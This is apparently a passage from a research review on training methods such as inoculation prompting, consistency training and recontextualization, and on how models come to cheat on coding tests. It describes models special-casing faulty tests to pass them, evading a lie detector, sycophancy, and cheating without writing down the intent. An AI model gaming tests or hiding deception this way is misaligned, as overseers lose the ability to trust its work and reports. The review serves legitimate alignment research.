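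This internal similarity predicted how strongly a prompt brought back misalignment, with rank correlations of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger. Similarity between the prompts' texts predicted this less well, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. The difference was greater when models were inoculated against writing in capitals, with correlations of about 0.9 for internal similarity and slightly negative ones for text similarity.

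These results help explain how a harmless prompt, or one with the opposite meaning, can act as a cue. The model may represent it much as it represents the training prompt. A developer could use the measurement to choose prompts for testing. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement can't establish the cause, because they didn't change the model's internal activity and check whether its behaviour changed too.

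### Copying the default over the trigger

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, try to remove the trigger after inoculation. Consistency training makes a model respond in the same way to two versions of an input. In general form, it minimises the average of

d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) )

where x is the question, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it, f is whatever should stay the same, and d measures the difference. In the variant that worked best here, f is the model's answer. The developer takes an inoculated model, collects about 200 of its answers without the inoculation prompt, and then fine-tunes it to give those same answers with the prompt in place.

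Gautam and Shah tested three open models on three kinds of harmful advice. They report that on extreme sports, restoring the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers between 28.9% and 40.4% of the time. Consistency training brought this close to zero for all three models, and behaviour without the prompt stayed good. The same amount of extra training on ordinary instructions helped only partly, so matching the answers made a difference beyond the extra training.

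The repair also worked on prompts that were not used in its training. Across 17 prompts, including paraphrases and indirect role-play requests, misalignment fell to 4% or less, except on the bluntest request for malice in two of the three subjects. However, each rate for a single model is based on only 40 answers, and Dubiński and colleagues' results show that it is hard to anticipate every cue.

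Consistency training copies the model's default behaviour, whether that behaviour is good or bad. It works here because the default behaviour is good after inoculation. Gautam and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the method can also reinforce misalignment a model already has.

### Inoculating only some of the examples

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues change the training data instead. If every example has the same inoculation prompt, the model gets no evidence about where the bad behaviour should stop or whether the good behaviour should continue without the prompt. In their method, stratified inoculation, a classifier identifies, with high confidence, examples free of the bad behaviour. Those examples get varied prompts that don't ask for that behaviour, and the rest keep the inoculation prompt.

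In one of the five settings, a model should learn to answer in French but not to write in capitals. Most of the examples show both habits and carry the inoculation prompt, which asks for capitals. The safe examples are in French with normal lettering. Their prompts include a neutral instruction, an unrelated fact, a request for lowercase letters and an order to ignore a request for capitals. The model therefore sees good answers paired with prompts that closely resemble the inoculation prompt.

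In the main experiments, the method worked with only 250 distinct safe examples, repeated to fill 1,250 of the 5,000 training places. Across the five settings, unwanted behaviour when prompts contained no request for it fell to about the level of a model trained only on safe examples. Compared with ordinary inoculation, the models also kept more of the wanted behaviour, and emergent misalignment fell further in the two settings with harmful advice.

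The model still behaves badly when given the exact inoculation prompt, much as it does when given a bad token after labelled pretraining. Adding that prompt to some safe examples weakens the link between the prompt and the bad behaviour. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tied the behaviour to a password that a developer could block, though in some settings the password partly worked without the inoculation prompt.

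They then introduced mistakes into the sorting, which is the closest thing here to a test of labeller error. Marking safe examples as bad did little harm, but marking bad examples as safe caused the bad behaviour to spread to neutral prompts, and it spread further as the errors increased. These errors were random, and the researchers warn that a real classifier's mistakes may follow patterns and have different effects.

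### What this means for a good label

A good label could, in the same way, reduce how much good behaviour carries over to prompts without the label. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" 60% of the time without a label and 90% of the time after "Quality: good", because it has already learned what those words mean. The training force on the correct answer is then 0.4 without the label and 0.1 with it. The label makes the good example less surprising, so training on it changes the model's unlabelled answers less.

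None of these studies trained a model to be honest or careful under a good label and then removed it. The nearest evidence suggests that good behaviour can become tied to whatever prompt accompanies it. Wanted behaviour was lost under a fixed prompt in several of the seven repeated set-ups and in Dymkiewicz and colleagues' experiments. In Tan and colleagues' first example, the prompt about Spanish made GPT-4.1 less likely to learn to write in capitals, although the prompt had nothing to do with capitals.

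The comparison between inoculation prompts and quality labels has limits. Most of these experiments start with a model that already behaves well, so it returns to good behaviour when the prompt is removed. A model that learns from labels during pretraining has no earlier good behaviour to return to. Developers also use inoculation so that the behaviour disappears with the prompt, but they would usually want the behaviour learned under a good label to stay when the label is removed.

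Wichers and colleagues also put inoculation prompts on clean data, so that the prompt asked for a fault and the answer didn't show it. They found no significant loss of performance on the main tasks when the prompt was removed. This suggests that good behaviour doesn't always stay tied to the prompt it was trained with. The mismatch may even help, since a good answer is surprising after a request for a bad one. But instruction following got worse in one of the two settings where they measured it.

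Stratified inoculation suggests that developers would do better to label the bad text and show good text under many kinds of prompt, or none, than to put a good label on every good example. The NVIDIA study of labelled pretraining supports this, since the model's default behavior improved most when the unlabelled text was cleanest. As in consistency training, developers could also collect answers under the good label and train the model to give them without it.

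Either approach would make good behaviour less dependent on the label, but both, like self-distillation, would carry the labeller's mistakes into the default.

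## Correct labels that still taught cheating

Many of the failures in earlier sections come from labellers who approve the wrong things, but correcting the labels doesn't always prevent cheating. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) trained a model only on honest answers to coding problems, with no labelling mistakes, and it cheated more often than before.

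### Honest answers from a prompt that invited cheating

Each problem asked for a short Python function and came with a few tests, one of which expected the wrong output. A function could pass every test only by cheating, which here meant checking for the faulty test's input and returning the wrong value it expected. The procedure had three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini answered the problems under a system prompt that told it to get every test to pass, if necessary by writing special cases for the faulty ones. It cheated 28% of the time.
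2. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, removed the cheating ones and kept one honest answer at random. This left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on those examples with the system prompt removed.

The fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. A control model trained on the same honest answers, but with the system prompt left in place, cheated less than the original. The same correct answers therefore raised or lowered cheating depending on the prompt they were paired with in training.

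One reader suspected that the language model that sorted the answers had missed some that cheated. Azarbal had read many of the examples by hand and removed two or three that it had missed. The effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version, where the model reasoned about a problem and then picked either honest or cheating code, so sorting the answers needed no judgement.

Azarbal and colleagues also report that training on honest answers without the system prompt produced nearly as much cheating as "standard" training on only cheating answers. This result is less bad than it sounds because, as another reader pointed out, the standard training kept the prompt that asked for cheating, which makes it a form of inoculation. Training on cheating answers without the prompt produced the most cheating of all.

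### Which honest answers training favours

Keeping only the honest answers and training the model to imitate them is success conditioning. Russo proved that exact success conditioning never makes a policy worse than the one that produced the data. Here, GPT-4o-mini produced the data under the cheating prompt, so the theorem doesn't rule out that the trained model is worse than GPT-4o-mini as people normally use it.

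A formula from *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) helps to show what the removed prompt leaves behind. It measures how much an added instruction changes the probability of a response y to a problem x:

A(x, y) = log π₀(y | x, C_s) − log π₀(y | x, C₀)

Here π₀ is the original model, C_s is the context with the instruction, and C₀ is a neutral context. The paper uses this score to explain inoculation, which adds the instruction during training.

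Azarbal and colleagues took the instruction away, so the score counts in the opposite direction. Let h be the share of cheating responses to a problem under the cheating prompt. Each honest response then appears in the training data with probability π₀(y | x, C_s)/(1 − h). To match the data under the neutral prompt, an exact learner has to change the log-probability of that response by

A(x, y) − log(1 − h)

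The second term is the same for every honest response to the problem, but the first varies. Suppose h is 0.28, and one honest response discusses the tests at length and has a probability of 3% under the cheating prompt and 1% under the neutral one. Another honest response doesn't mention the tests and has a probability of 2% under the cheating prompt and 4% under the neutral one. Training multiplies the probability of the first response by 4.2 and that of the second by 0.7. Both responses are correctly labelled honest, but training favours the one that the cheating prompt made more likely.

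An exact learner would still never cheat on these problems, because the data contain no cheating. The rise in cheating must come from how a real network generalises from 146 examples.

### What the reasoning taught

Azarbal and colleagues trace the effect to the reasoning the model writes before its code. The label depended only on the final code, but fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the whole response. In one training example, the task is to return the smallest of three numbers, and a faulty test gives 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. In its reasoning, the model notes the error, considers adding a condition to work around it, and then settles on the correct function. In another example, the model plans to return the wrong number to satisfy a test, but then writes correct code.

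A small invented calculation shows how such examples could increase cheating. Suppose a model thinks about faulty tests in 10% of its answers and cheats in half of those, and cheats in 2% of the rest. Its cheating rate is

0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 6.8%

Now train it on honest answers, half of which think about the tests. The model learns to think about them half the time. The honest endings also teach it to cheat less in both cases, say 20% and 1% of the time. The rate becomes

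0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.01 = 10.5%

After training, the model is less likely to cheat when it thinks about faulty tests, but it thinks about them five times as often. If it had already been thinking about them in 60% of its answers before training, the same training would have lowered its cheating from 30.8% to 10.5%.

The researchers also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers, with similar results. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training. All of them ended up cheating more than they did after training with the system prompt left in place. One reader expected much longer training on honest answers to eventually push cheating below its starting rate in any model. That would also fit the calculation, but the post reports no such run.

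### How surprising is it?

The post first printed only a few very suspicious pieces of reasoning, and a reader asked how typical they were. Of ten examples drawn at random, two were as suspicious as the printed ones, one was borderline and seven looked innocent. Azarbal and colleagues then had a language model check the reasoning across the training data:

| What the reasoning does | Share of examples |
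|---|---|
| Mentions a test case | 50% |
| States an intention to pass the tests | 32% |
| Notices that a test is wrong | 20% |

Several readers found the result less surprising for this reason, and they have a point. If the model was trying to pass the tests in a third of the examples, only the final answers are honest. One reader also noted that developers already use this technique on purpose, under the name context distillation. A model answers with a helpful instruction in its prompt and is then trained on those answers without the instruction, so that it behaves as if the instruction were always there. Azarbal and colleagues did this with a harmful instruction. They agree that the direction of the effect isn't very surprising, but they did not expect it to outweigh the honest final answers in every example.

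Another possible explanation is that the filter skewed the data. When a problem is hard to cheat on, the model may go no further than talking about the tests. If the filter mostly removed problems that are easy to cheat on, the remaining data would contain too much of this talk. But keeping one honest answer out of ten attempts at each problem limits the skew, because even if the model cheats on a problem 90% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten answers is honest.

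The text might also carry a signal that no reader could see. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output that has no visible connection to the trait. This usually works only if both models started from the same base. The honest answers also affected other base models, so Azarbal and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation, but they say it may be why the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini.

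A later finding makes the test with other models less decisive. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method for choosing pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, from an existing dataset. In the notation above, the method scores each pair by

A(x, preferred answer) − A(x, rejected answer)

and selects pairs on the basis of this score. The selected pairs look unrelated to the instruction in C_s, but a model trained on them starts to follow it, even if it has a different base from the model that did the scoring. Nobody has to change a label for this to happen. Choosing which correctly labelled pairs to keep is enough.

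### Outcome labels and reasons

If training on the code alone, without the reasoning, no longer increased cheating, the reasoning would be the cause. Several readers asked for this test, and Azarbal agreed that it would be very useful.

The closest evidence comes from the inoculation experiments of Dubiński and colleagues, where keeping the reasoning in the training text halved misalignment under the restored prompt. That reasoning gave an innocent explanation for the bad behaviour, whereas the reasoning in the coding data introduced a motive for cheating that was absent from the visible prompt. Reasoning seems to matter in both cases, with an effect that depends on its content. Dubiński and colleagues also switched reasoning off when they tested the models, so the reasoning in training examples can change a model's answers even when the model doesn't reason aloud.

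Turner thinks the coding result supports a general view of reinforcement learning, in which a reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded answer. The experiment supports a narrower claim. As one commenter argued, training makes a written line of reasoning more likely to recur, but it does so by strengthening whichever computations in the network most easily produce the same words. Those may not be the computations that produced them the first time.

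Training a model on outcome labels can also make its reasons worse while its verdicts stay correct. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found this in reward models that explain their judgements. When training checked only whether the model preferred the same answer as people, the model stopped verifying answers carefully and relied on superficial cues that led to similar verdicts. Scoring the reasons as well improved their agreement with human reasons by about 12% on the kind of data used in training, but by only 1.4% on creative writing.

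A developer could likewise label the reasoning in the coding examples and remove the suspicious cases. This is fairly safe with a fixed dataset, but penalising such cases during reinforcement learning is riskier because the model may learn to cheat without writing down its intention.

### Recontextualization

Azarbal, Gillioz, Turner and six other researchers reversed the effect with a method called recontextualization. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages some misbehaviour, a scorer rates them as usual, and the model then trains on them under a prompt that permits or requests the misbehaviour. In the formula, C_s is now the discouraging prompt and C₀ is the permissive one, so training favours the answers that the discouraging prompt made more likely.

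The team tested this with scorers that rewarded the wrong thing:

| Task | Model | What the scorer wrongly rewarded | Result with recontextualization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that reveal a crude measure of success, such as keywords | GPT-4.1-mini | Gaming the measure | Gaming fell below its starting level, though it rose with standard training |
| Coding problems with one wrong test out of three | GPT-4.1-mini | Passing the wrong test | Less cheating than with standard training |
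| Emails checked by a lie detector that catches 70% of lies | Llama-3.1-8B | Lies that escape detection | Less deception than with standard training |
| General conversation | Qwen3-8B-Base | Agreeing with the user | Less sycophancy, with answers of similar quality |

In the first task, gaming increased when the model wrote and trained under the same prompt, even if that prompt discouraged gaming. Training under a different prompt didn't help if that prompt was irrelevant. A general request to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better than a description of the particular trick, so a developer may not need to know exactly how the scorer can be fooled. In the coding task, the best combination was to forbid cheating when the model wrote its answers and request it in training.

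The lie-detector result is weaker than it first appeared. The team later found that the training algorithm had been skipping many updates because the model assigned very different probabilities to the same answer under the two prompts. This kept the model closer to its starting point, and random prompts with no bearing on honesty worked about as well. The team has since recommended a different calculation.

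The same experiment included a version of inoculation, with an instruction to lie both when the model wrote its emails and when it trained on them. It didn't produce the benefit that the fine-tuning results would suggest. One of the researchers suggested that asking for lies also puts more lies into the data, which partly cancels the protection. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a finding by Wong and others that inoculation protects only partly against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Recontextualization avoids asking for the bad behaviour while the model is writing.

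The main results come from neutral prompts, with neither the discouragement nor the permission, so they are a label-removal test. The team also ran a contrary-context test by asking the trained models to misbehave. The models misbehaved most often in this test, but their improvement over standard training was also largest. Training had already paired good answers with similar requests, so the test doesn't show how the models would handle an unfamiliar kind of pressure.

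### What it costs

Recontextualization trains a model on answers that disregard part of the prompt, which can make it worse at following instructions. In the sycophancy experiment, the model scored 60.1 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, before this stage of training. It scored 57.6 after standard training and about 55.5 after the three recontextualized versions. On AlpacaEval, which measures general answer quality, it scored 31.8 after standard training and between 29.3 and 31.9 after the recontextualized versions. The models also became harder to get to misbehave on request, which is usually welcome but can hinder a developer trying to reproduce a fault.

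Recontextualization did worse than standard training when the scorer was good. With a lie detector that caught 95% of lies, standard training cut deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualization cut it only to 6.0%. When every lie was counted as worthless, the reward was 1.90 with standard training and 1.71 with recontextualization. A developer who doesn't know how good the scorer is can't tell in advance which method will do better. The team also worries that recontextualization's benefit could fade in long training runs if the model comes to behave the same way under both prompts.

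Together with the first experiment, these results show that a label can be right about every answer and still not determine what the model learns from it. The prompt that produced an answer also shaped it, and if the model trains on that answer under a different prompt, part of the first prompt's influence becomes the model's default behaviour. The model learned to cheat when the first prompt encouraged cheating, and learned restraint when that prompt discouraged it.

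### Putting the missing information in a label

A developer could also close the gap by telling the model how its training examples were produced. Harris and colleagues tried something close to this in two small experiments. They left the feedback flawed but accurately described the flaw in the input, then asked the model to follow a better standard at test time.

In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on articles with one of four political slants, each labelled with its slant. They then gave the model the label "unbiased", which had never appeared in training. It gave even-handed answers 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The labels therefore helped only when they were accurate. But the original model had scored 82.0% under the same instruction, so even accurate labels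 only limited the damage from slanted training data.

In the second experiment, which used reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was right. It earned a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer and a reward of s for agreeing with one. The value of s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and a label in the prompt indicated it. At test time the label described an evaluator who gave no credit for false agreement. The model then agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with shuffled ones. Six of the nine training runs learned to use the label, and the other three stayed sycophantic.

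The new label required little generalization. Whenever s was below 1, correcting the user earned more reward than agreeing, so the model had already been rewarded for honesty under the stricter training labels. Harris and colleagues describe both experiments as proofs of concept and leave a comparison with inoculation to later work.

None of these experiments put an explicit quality label on honest answers that came from a cheating prompt. An experimenter could repeat the coding study with "Quality: good" in front of each of the 146 examples. The label would be accurate, but it wouldn't account for how much of the reasoning dwells on the tests, and the model might learn to associate "good" with looking for ways to pass them. Labelling the reasoning and the code separately would test whether more precise labels prevent this.

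The recontextualization team has also considered adding a request for misbehaviour only to the answers a monitor flags, which would combine a bad label with hindsight relabeling. Their first experiments were inconclusive about whether this avoids the usual problems of training against a monitor, and any misbehaviour the monitor missed would still go into training as if it were good.

It is also unclear whether these results hold at larger scale. The coding effect comes from 146 short examples, and Azarbal and colleagues say it is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. Commercial training mixes many kinds of tasks, only some of which encourage cheating, so the harm from a missing prompt and the benefit of recontextualization could both be much smaller there.
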